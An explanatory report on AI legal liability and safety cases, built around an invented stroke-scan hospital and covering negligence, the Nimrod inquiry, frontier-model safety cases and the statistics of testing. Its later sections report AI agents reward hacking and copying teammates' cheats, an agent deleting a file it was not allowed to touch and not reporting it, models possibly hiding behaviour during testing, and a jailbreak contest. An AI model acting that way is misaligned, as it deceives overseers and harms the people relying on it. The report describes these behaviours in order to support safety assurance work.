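# Legal Liability and Technical Safety Assurance for High-Impact AI Systems

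## What liability law and safety assurance each ask

Legal liability for artificial intelligence is the set of rules courts and regulators use to decide who must take responsibility, usually by paying money, when an AI system injures someone or damages property. Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both concern the same accidents and often the same documents, but judges apply liability rules after something has gone wrong, while engineers gather most assurance evidence before anyone relies on the system.

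In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to read 50,000 brain scans a year, of which 1,000 show a stroke. The system misses 40 of those strokes, while radiologists alone would miss 60. One of the 40 patients goes home untreated, loses the use of an arm, and sues. The hospital's lawyers find in its records that misses have fallen by a third since it adopted the system.

The records are accurate, but they do not settle the patient's claim. Before the system was used, the engineers had to decide whether its risk was acceptable across all the scans it would read. They forecast about 40 misses a year, compared with 60 for radiologists, and judged the system good enough, though they could not know which patients it would miss. The court has to decide, after the harm, whether this hospital must pay this patient. The lower total does not even show whether the AI left this patient worse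 off. The records are equally consistent with a system that catches 20 patients whom radiologists would have missed and misses nobody new, and with one that catches all 60 but misses 40 whom a radiologist would have caught.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, treats the difficulty as part of an old dispute among legal theorists about how probabilities for a population relate to proof in a single case. Berz argues that statistics help a policymaker write rules for a whole health service but are much less help to a judge deciding one patient's case. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already use AI to assess stroke scans.

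### Hazard, risk and residual risk

In safety assurance, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a scan that shows a stroke but comes back labelled clear. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk in medical devices, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. Policy bodies sometimes use "hazard" for an event instead. In its public monitor of AI incidents, the OECD files a news story as a hazard when harm is plausible but nobody has yet reported any, as in *UK Doctors and NHS Face Legal Risks Over AI Errors in Healthcare* (2026).

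Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen precautions are in place. The hospital's 40 misses a year are part of its residual risk because they occur despite any second readings and alarms. That figure is only a frequency. A full statement of the risk would also include how badly the missed patients fare and how many of the 49,000 patients without a stroke receive a false alarm and needless treatment. According to NHS guidance on digital regulation, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to document their risk analysis and communicate the residual risk.

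*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, gives two conditions for accepting that remaining risk. The risk must be at least tolerable, meaning that its likelihood and severity fall below some threshold, and the people responsible must have reduced it as far as possible. Beating the radiologists might meet the first condition, but the hospital would fail the second if it could cheaply prevent five more misses by sending blurred scans to a second reader. Engineers usually justify accepting the risk in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

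Even when an AI system makes few errors in total, they may also fall unevenly across groups of patients. Ryan and colleagues analysed an AI tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop complications within six months. The patient records behind it had more missing values for people from deprived backgrounds, so the tool may perform worse for them. The example of the invented hospital also assumes that the totals are known. Berz distinguishes the absolute risk that an AI system errs (40 in 1,000 here) from the marginal risk, which is the difference that using it makes compared with human judgement (20 fewer misses), and finds both hard to establish in practice. Developers' performance figures come from their own training and validation data, and clinicians can seldom tell whether those data resemble their own patients.

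In this report, an AI system is high-impact if its failure can kill or injure people, deprive them of important services or cause widespread damage. Systems that read stroke scans, drive cars or control power grids all qualify. The US government has a narrower test for its own agencies. Under that test, quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Patient diagnosis is presumed to be high-impact, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. But the federal personnel agency, in OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, takes the view that an output is generally not a principal basis once an official has independently reviewed the data, evaluated the reasoning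 and adopted the result. This report's definition has no such exception, because a radiologist who checks the AI's reading may make a missed stroke less likely but does not make it less harmful to the patient.

### The parties and the routes to responsibility

Software usually reaches the patient through several organisations. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of English lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement on how existing law treats these organisations. It does not bind courts, though judges will probably consult it. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who sat in the Taskforce's expert group, lists the participants that the statement recognises: data providers, developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build), application developers, hosting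 suppliers, users and affected third parties.

For the stroke system, the data providers might be hospitals that supplied old scans, the application developer is the company that built the reader, and a cloud firm hosts it. The hospital and its radiologists are the users. Two terms are enough to describe the parties in most disputes. The developer is the organisation that builds or trains an AI model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, bank or employer. The NHS gives each separate safety duties. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes one standard for manufacturers of health software and another for the care organisations that use it. The AI system cannot be a defendant, because it is not a legal person.

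A claim against these parties can have several legal bases. One is contract, which binds those who have made promises to each other. If the developer promised the hospital that the system would detect 98 per cent of strokes and it detects 96, the hospital may have a claim, even if the system outperforms the hospital's radiologists. The Taskforce expects companies in a supply chain to divide liability among themselves mainly by contract. The patient has no agreement with the developer, so a claim against it would need another legal basis.

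Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and it requires no contract. A hospital might be negligent if it installed the stroke system without teaching its staff to use it. For this reason, Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises healthcare providers to train users before deployment.

Product liability makes those who supply a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. A defect is, roughly, a lack of the safety that the law entitles people to expect, and a robot whose software drives its arm into a bystander is a plain example. Software sold by itself is harder to place. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under the current English statute. In the United States no state court has clearly resolved the matter, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort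 Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. (Torts are civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which the injured person can sue.)

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careful. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities. For example, a company that stores explosives in a town must pay if they damage its neighbours' houses, however well it guarded the store. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) suggest that the most capable AI systems could conceivably qualify too, though they add that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category.

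Finally, regulators can act without an injured claimant. An agency that requires reports of serious incidents might fine a developer for concealing one, even if it hurt nobody.

One accident can start several of these processes. In 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. As Ryan and colleagues recount, prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim without admitting fault. The safety driver, who had been distracted, was convicted of endangerment. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test who bears civil liability when such systems fail. Most claims are also settled, which is one reason so little case law exists.

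Commentators disagree about how much new law AI needs, but none of the three discussed here doubts that the ordinary law of negligence applies to it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general rules of tort and contract can already handle AI, and the Taskforce reached a similar conclusion for England. Ramakrishnan agrees that negligence should be the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models, and considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. But he thinks rules that apply before harm occurs are also urgently needed.

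### The four parts of a negligence claim

A claimant in negligence must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. American lawyers often split causation into two elements, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take care. The hospital owes one to its patients. Developers also owe a general duty to people they foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, but the customer has no negligence claim against the developer under current American doctrine.

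Breach is a failure to take the level of care that the court requires, known as the standard of care. A wrong result is not enough to establish breach because, as Berz puts the English rule, the law imposes liability for failing to make a reasonable choice, and a reasonable choice can turn out badly. Courts consider how large the risk was, how serious the potential harm was, how burdensome the precautions were and how useful the activity was. Engineers weigh similar factors when they decide whether they have reduced the risk far enough, so their records matter in court. Ryan and colleagues point out that the same safety case helps people foresee harm and assign responsibility for preventing it before use, and helps lawyers find where the precautions failed after an accident. Evidence of diligence helps a defendant when liability depends on fault, but it gives no such defence when liability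 is strict.

The stroke patient therefore has to show more than the missed scan. She might show that the hospital bought the system without checking it on patients like hers, or that a radiologist passed a scan as clear despite a visible clot. Keeping the old method would also have carried legal risk for the hospital. The Taskforce warned that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

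To prove causation, a claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act or product. This is the but-for test. In a negligence claim, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. If the hospital's fault was a lack of training, the patient must show that a trained radiologist would probably have overruled the AI early enough for treatment to save the arm. The injury must also be of a foreseeable kind.

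In liability law, damage means actual loss. If a second doctor had spotted the stroke in time to prevent any injury, the patient would have had nothing to claim for. An engineer would still record the event as a system failure, because the next patient might not see a second doctor.

The claimant must prove that breach and causation are each more likely than not. An English hospital faces further exposure because it owes patients a duty that it cannot delegate to a supplier. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if its decision to allow the AI was not negligent.

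### What liability is for

Lawyers usually give two purposes of holding someone liable. Compensation moves the loss from the injured person to whoever is responsible for it. Deterrence gives people who create risks a reason to reduce them.

More invented figures illustrate how deterrence is supposed to work. Suppose each missed stroke does £1 million of damage, and a second reader for blurred scans would cost £2 million a year and prevent five misses. The reader would spare patients £5 million of damage, but a hospital that never pays for misses would save £2 million by not hiring one. Making the hospital pay for that damage gives it a financial reason to hire the reader.

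A measure can compensate patients without deterring carelessness, or deter without compensating. A public insurance fund could compensate all 40 patients without giving the hospital any new reason for care, while a regulator's fine deters but leaves the patient with nothing. The two purposes can also favour different rules. Each patient's loss is the same whether the hospital misses 40 strokes a year or 60, so the total doesn't affect the case for compensation, but it matters a great deal for deterrence. Suppose the hospital had to pay for every miss by the AI, at £40 million a year, but paid for radiologists' misses only when they were careless, which might be ten of the 60, or £10 million. It would save money by switching the AI off, and 20 more patients a year would go home with an undetected stroke. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for foundation models because of a related worry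 that developers would hold back uses whose benefits go mostly to other people.

Van der Merwe and colleagues identify two limits to deterrence through liability. A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to guard against losses beyond that amount. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to harms such as election interference, which cause no single person physical injury or property damage. Because of these limits, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if forced to pick one, but they want both.

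Many legal theorists add a purpose besides compensation and deterrence, which is justice between the two parties. On this view, someone who wrongs another person owes that person redress. Ramakrishnan believes this idea is at the core of tort law but mostly sets it aside when choosing liability rules for AI, partly because preventing a biological catastrophe plausibly matters far more than fairness between two litigants. That reasoning is persuasive for catastrophes but much weaker for a missed stroke, because the harm falls on one patient and the hospital's good results with everybody else give her no redress.

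## How a safety case argues that an AI system is safe enough

Before the hospital switched on its stroke system, somebody had to justify accepting 40 missed strokes a year. In many dangerous industries, engineers set out that justification in a safety case. British nuclear operators adopted the method in 1965, eight years after the fire at Windscale, and offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing followed, each after its own disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects the method with a change in how Britain regulates. The regulator sets a goal instead of prescribing, say, the thickness of a wall, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to show how it meets that goal. This approach suits technology that changes faster than rulebooks do, which is part of its appeal for AI.

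### Building one for the stroke system

A safety case starts with a top claim, which must be precise enough that someone could show it to be false. "The system is safe" is too vague, so the hospital might instead claim that its radiologists can use the system to read adults' brain scans, on the two scanner models it now owns, with acceptable safety and fewer missed strokes than before. Most of this claim describes the intended use and conditions. Children's scans and scans from a borrowed mobile unit fall outside it, so the hospital needs a way to keep both away from the system.

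The next step is to identify the hazards. The obvious ones are a missed stroke and a false alarm, which matters because drugs that dissolve clots can cause bleeding. A less obvious one is a correct result that arrives too late for treatment. Engineers usually keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard and what the organisation is doing about it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the usual order of response, in which engineers remove a hazard if they can and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The hospital cannot rule out missed strokes, since some clots barely show on a scan.

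The author then divides the top claim into sub-claims narrow enough for evidence to support, and lists the assumptions behind each one. The hospital's sub-claims and assumptions might look like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists using the system detect at least 96 per cent of strokes | A trial on the hospital's past scans, checked against final diagnoses | Radiologists look as carefully on a busy night as they did in the trial |
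| False alarms rarely lead to needless treatment | Records of a stroke doctor examining each flagged patient before giving drugs | A stroke doctor is always on duty |
| Results arrive in time for treatment | Logs of reading times, and a drill with the system switched off | Demand stays near 50,000 scans a year |
| Misses do not fall mainly on one group | Trial results broken down by age, sex and ethnicity | The trial included enough patients from each group to reveal a difference |

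Evidence supports a claim only through reasoning that connects the two. For example, a trial on last year's scans supports a forecast for next year only if the two sets of patients are alike, and working out how far a given number of scans can support the forecast is a separate statistical problem. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument about an AI model for leaving out this reasoning and linking evidence directly to the claim that the model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. To make such gaps visible, many engineers draw the argument as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the reasoning and evidence beneath it.

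Finally, the author and reviewers look for ways the argument could fail. Radiologists who have seen the system get a thousand scans right may stop looking closely at the ones it labels clear. The trial may have left out blurred scans.

The hospital may also have stopped reducing risk too early. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a risk owner can stop only when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the earlier example, a second reader for blurred scans would cost £2 million a year and prevent £5 million of damage, so the hospital needs one. It would still need one at £6 million, because the cost would only slightly exceed the damage prevented. A competent reviewer would send the case back, and once the hospital had hired the reader, the forecast would fall from 40 misses to 35.

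### From the model to its setting

An accuracy figure describes a model, but patient outcomes also depend on how the hospital uses the model's output. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is a template for connecting a model's accuracy to those outcomes. Habli and colleagues arrange it in levels, with an ethical argument at the top about who benefits and who bears the risk. Below it is an argument about the whole system in the setting where it is used, and below that an argument about the AI model itself. Engineers must be able to trace each technical requirement back to a real-world danger.

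One example is a satellite that detects wildfires. If the emergency services miss a fire, it may spread and kill people, so the system must identify 95 per cent of the active fires its instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the services within three hours of the fire starting. If they respond to a false alert, a real fire may go unattended, so false alerts must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. Setting the detection requirement at 95 per cent is already a decision about residual risk, because a system that misses one fire in 20 would still meet it.

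In another example, researchers changed how they trained an AI model to make it safer. The model recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can injure the patient, and the model recommended a large jump in 35 per cent of cases, whereas clinicians treating the same patients had made one in 3 per cent. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in dose, added a penalty for large jumps to its training objective, and retrained it. The rate fell to 8 per cent. That is still more than double the clinicians' rate, and large jumps are only a proxy for injuries. But a developer who had looked only at the model's overall performance might never have noticed the problem.

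The system argument has to cover what happens both within and outside the stated conditions. It also has to describe how people work in practice, which may differ from the written procedure. In intensive care, nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency they sometimes start on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription before an infusion could start could delay urgent treatment, even if its dose calculations were perfect.

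At the top level, the author has to defend how benefits and risks are distributed among people. If the stroke system caught more strokes overall but missed more in one ethnic group, the overall improvement would not be enough. The hospital would have to justify the disparity openly or correct it.

Habli and colleagues offer the BIG argument as a template and call for case studies on actual AI systems. The argument is harder to apply when a company builds a model without a particular use in mind. Habli and colleagues argue that safety depends on context, so nobody can finish the assessment until someone chooses a use. But some behaviour, such as a model hiding what it does during testing, is worrying in any setting, and they want developers to rule it out before then.

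### What frontier developers argue instead

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, cannot list every use in advance, so they usually start from outcomes that would be unacceptable anywhere, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that much later work builds on. The developer describes everything it plans to deploy, including monitoring software and human reviewers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then argues that no part of the system, alone or in combination with others, is likely to cause the unacceptable outcomes. Somebody has to choose the probability below which an outcome counts as unlikely, and *Safety Cases* mentions 0.1 per cent as an example.

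The reasons an AI system might be safe enough can be compared to the reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant, in jail, or honest.

One way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it lacks a dangerous ability. Testers work out how someone might use the model to make a weapon, then give it harmless substitute tasks, such as answering questions about the relevant biology. The model may fail only because the testers prompted it poorly, so they also train it on worked examples and test it again. A second failure is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. But testers will not think of every way to misuse the model, and new software built around it may later give it abilities it lacked during testing. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

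A developer can instead argue that its safeguards hold. The model may be able to do harm, but restrictions and monitoring prevent it, and testers check these safeguards by trying to get around them. It is harder to justify an argument that the model itself can be trusted. The developer has to show that a model capable of causing a catastrophe reliably will not, even though it may meet a rare input that no test included, or may be behaving well only until it has a better opportunity to do harm. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling this out would take fundamental advances in research. For far more powerful systems, they add that developers could rely on AI advisers that have themselves proved trustworthy.

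In cybersecurity, OpenAI can no longer use the infant argument, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, for its strongest models. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that existing systems seemed incapable of causing the catastrophes they considered. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore has to show that its safeguards against cyberattacks hold or that the model can be trusted.

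Anthropic and Google DeepMind had added safety cases to their safety frameworks by 2025, though Habli and colleagues describe the cases companies had published as preliminary. OpenAI was still working towards them in 2026. That September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

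OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a report in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release.

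Documentation during training partly addresses an objection from Feakins and colleagues that frontier safety cases have mostly been made at the moment of release. Aircraft engineers' confidence in an engine comes from decisions they made throughout its design as well as from tests. A developer that finds nothing wrong in its final tests but has no record of such decisions has a much weaker argument.

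It also matters who can reject the argument. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group and to assess the risks of wide internal use before it begins. The following month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. The reviews OpenAI described in November do come before staff use, but the advisory group and the board committee are both part of OpenAI.

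### The Nimrod and its safety case

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and its crew died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

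*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became form-filling. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the exercise created a false sense of security and drew resources away from managing safety, so it may have been worse than having no document. A hospital could make the same assumption after using its stroke system for two years without a known incident, particularly since a patient sent home with a missed stroke may be treated elsewhere and never appear in its figures.

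One remedy is independent challenge. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, the Review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. But independence is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case already had an independent adviser. Reviewers also need enough time and information to find mistakes, and someone must be able to stop the project when they do. Outside audits of AI companies face the same difficulty. In a 2013 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave recalled that many of his 84 recommendations were about clarifying responsibility and simplifying procedures.

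Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator hear both sides, as in a trial. Haddon-Cave had earlier proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, but Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered that idea and rejected it. The rejection is a stronger reason not to replace safety cases than not to hear an opposing argument alongside them. For AI, using both seems worth trying, because someone who overlooks a danger when writing a safety case is unlikely to list it among the counter-arguments.

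A safety case needs updating because an argument that was once sound can stop being so. A modification for refuelling in the air contributed to the Nimrod's fire danger, and a software update or a new scanner could similarly invalidate the hospital's argument. Habli and colleagues want the safety case to change as evidence arrives from actual use. Clymer and colleagues would also have auditors withdraw a system's certification if new evidence invalidated its case.

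Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because the method looks sensible. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of making safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. But an organisation can easily produce the document without doing that work, as happened with the Nimrod.

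### What the document leaves open for a court

Suppose the stroke patient's lawyers use the hospital's safety case as evidence. They will find that the hospital expected dozens of missed strokes a year and accepted that risk. Engineers say the hospital "owns" the risk, but the patients bear it, and the patient who lost the use of her arm never agreed to it. Nor does accepting the risk show that the hospital was careless, because it may have foreseen exactly her kind of injury and still taken every reasonable precaution. The hospital could also have been careless despite an excellent safety case, for example if a radiologist never opened her scan.

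The top claim also covers a whole class of uses. Of the original 40 misses, 22 might come from the 100 strokes a year that appear on blurred scans, and 18 from the 900 on sharp ones. The claim of 96 per cent detection would still be true, but a patient whose scan was blurred because she moved would face a 22 per cent chance of a miss. A court would want to know which kind of scan she had and what the hospital did with it. Even the miss rate for blurred scans is calculated from 100 people, so it cannot establish whether a careful radiologist would have seen her clot.

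The assumptions may also fail when the system is used somewhere else. A second hospital buys the same system and receives the developer's safety case with it. Its scanners are older, and no radiologist is on duty overnight, so emergency doctors act on the system's label alone until morning. The developer's argument may be sound for the conditions it describes, but the second hospital has its own safety duties under the separate NHS standard for care organisations. If it files the developer's document without comparing it with the night rota, it has no argument for how it actually uses the system.

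## What testing and field data can show

A long run without an accident is evidence of safety, but only up to a limit that can be calculated. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying, for example, did not prove that it was safe. The same calculation limits what a hospital can claim from a trial of its stroke system.

### A run without failures

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p every time someone uses it, and no use affects the next. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance of n good uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

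(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 95 per cent describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate no more than 5 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

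In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial in Utah in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

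If the first 100 patients passed without an error, the rule would put the error rate below about 3 per cent. After 500, it would be below about 0.6 per cent. These figures are illustrative, not the pilot's results. The first stage can detect little, because an AI that made a serious error with one patient in 100 would still get through 100 patients without a serious error 37 per cent of the time, though it would almost never get through 500. If it made a serious error with one patient in 1,000, it would get through even 500 patients without one about 61 per cent of the time.

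In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If those 250 contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2 per cent for that class alone. Counting by class requires more reviews, but it prevents hundreds of easy renewals of one drug from hiding problems with another. After the first 250, reviewers sample about 10 per cent of prescriptions, so they have about a 90 per cent chance of missing an isolated error.

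Deciding whether a bound is low enough takes a value judgement as well as arithmetic. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, separate the factual claim that a system meets its safety threshold from the value judgement used to choose that threshold. An error rate of 3 per cent might be tolerable if the usual error leaves a patient with an ineffective cream, but it would be alarming in their example of an AI system that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the state's pilots, describes them as 12-month tests and does not treat an agreement with a company as an endorsement of its technology.

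### An interval for the stroke system

The factor of 3 is too small once a failure has occurred. A single error among Nolla's first 500 patients would raise the bound from 0.6 per cent to almost 1 per cent. With many failures, statisticians usually give a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data.

Suppose the hospital's trial included 1,000 patients with strokes and the system missed 40. Another 1,000 patients would probably have produced a slightly different number. If the true miss rate is p, the observed rate in samples of this size varies around it with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/1000), or about 0.6 percentage points here. A common method, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, keeps every value of p that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed 4 per cent:

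|0.04 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/1000)

The solution runs from roughly 3.0 to 5.4 per cent.

That is a problem for the hospital, which claimed in its safety case that radiologists using the system detect at least 96 per cent of strokes. Radiologists in the trial detected exactly 96 per cent, but the data are compatible with a true figure as low as 94.6 per cent. To support the claim at this level of confidence, they would have had to miss no more than 27 strokes. The hospital could lower its claim or test more patients.

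The comparison with radiologists is also less certain than it looks from the totals. If the radiologists' 60 misses came from a different 1,000 patients, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement would run from about one fewer miss to about 39 fewer, which only just rules out no improvement. The group of patients with blurred scans is so small that 22 misses in 100 strokes give a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 31 per cent for the miss rate.

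Even if the patients and the system stayed the same, chance alone could easily put next year's number of misses anywhere between 23 and 57. A rise from 40 to 50 would therefore not show that the hospital had let its standards slip. None of these intervals gives the probability that the AI caused a particular patient's injury, and causation needs separate proof.

### What breaks the inference

All these calculations assume that future uses resemble the ones already counted. In the hospital's trial, the system missed 22 per cent of strokes on blurred scans and 2 per cent on sharp ones. The forecast of 40 missed strokes a year assumes that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 stroke scans are blurred. If the hospital began admitting more restless patients and 200 were blurred, the system would miss 60, even though it read each kind of scan as well as before. The new rate would fall outside the original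 confidence interval.

A software update can also reduce the number of patients who count as evidence. If Nolla replaced its model after the 400th patient, a clean record at the 500th would include only 100 patients treated by the new version, and the bound would return to 3 per cent. The company could count all 500 only if it had good reason to think the update left prescribing unchanged. Developers often rerun old test cases after an update, which catches many new faults. But if they adjust each version until it passes the same cases, those cases gradually become less useful as a test.

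The failures may also be linked. A wrong rule about an allergy affects every patient who has that allergy, wherever the software runs, whereas a tired doctor's mistakes affect only that day's patients. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the effective number of trials. If people come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a group, then n people provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.2, 500 patients in groups of 20 are equivalent to about 104 independent patients. If the test found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would again be about 3 per cent.

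Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can pick up failures from each other. One such failure is reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six of the most advanced models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company that tests one agent at a time and then deploys hundreds together has therefore not measured how the agents affect each other, and 256 agents in one network do not count as 256 independent trials.

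Rare, severe harm is difficult to rule out even when every assumption holds. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a treatment kills fewer than one patient in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 patients without a death. Makers of automated cars face the same difficulty with fatal crashes. Engineers often count near misses instead because they are more common, but this works only if near misses and deaths have the same causes.

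Adversarial users undermine the assumptions most directly, because they look for inputs that make a system fail and try again when one doesn't work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes the results of a contest held in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent AI models 5.7 million messages to try to get past their safeguards, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts worked. Against the most resistant model, only 0.3 per cent worked. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them against that model would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

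The attempts were not independent, and success depended heavily on skill. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, averaging about 133 successes each. The average success rate therefore understates the danger from a skilled attacker and overstates the danger from an ordinary user.

### Testing general-purpose models

The hospital can test its stroke system on the one job it does. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues list evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming as the main evidence. Evaluations are set tests that measure either what a model can do or what it tends to do. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, as in Gray Swan's contest.

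A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a test in which three OpenAI models were given a simulated company network to attack. The researchers had not deliberately planted a way in, and the network's design had passed a security review. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result shows the models' ability, not what a customer could get them to do.

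A model may fail such a test only because it was prompted poorly, and it may pass by cheating. The US standards agency NIST found agents solving test problems with information that would not have been available in the real setting the test was meant to imitate. A developer who missed this would overestimate the model's skill.

Other evaluations measure how often a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. The best recent comparison is Gray Swan's test of 20 models for cheating by agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

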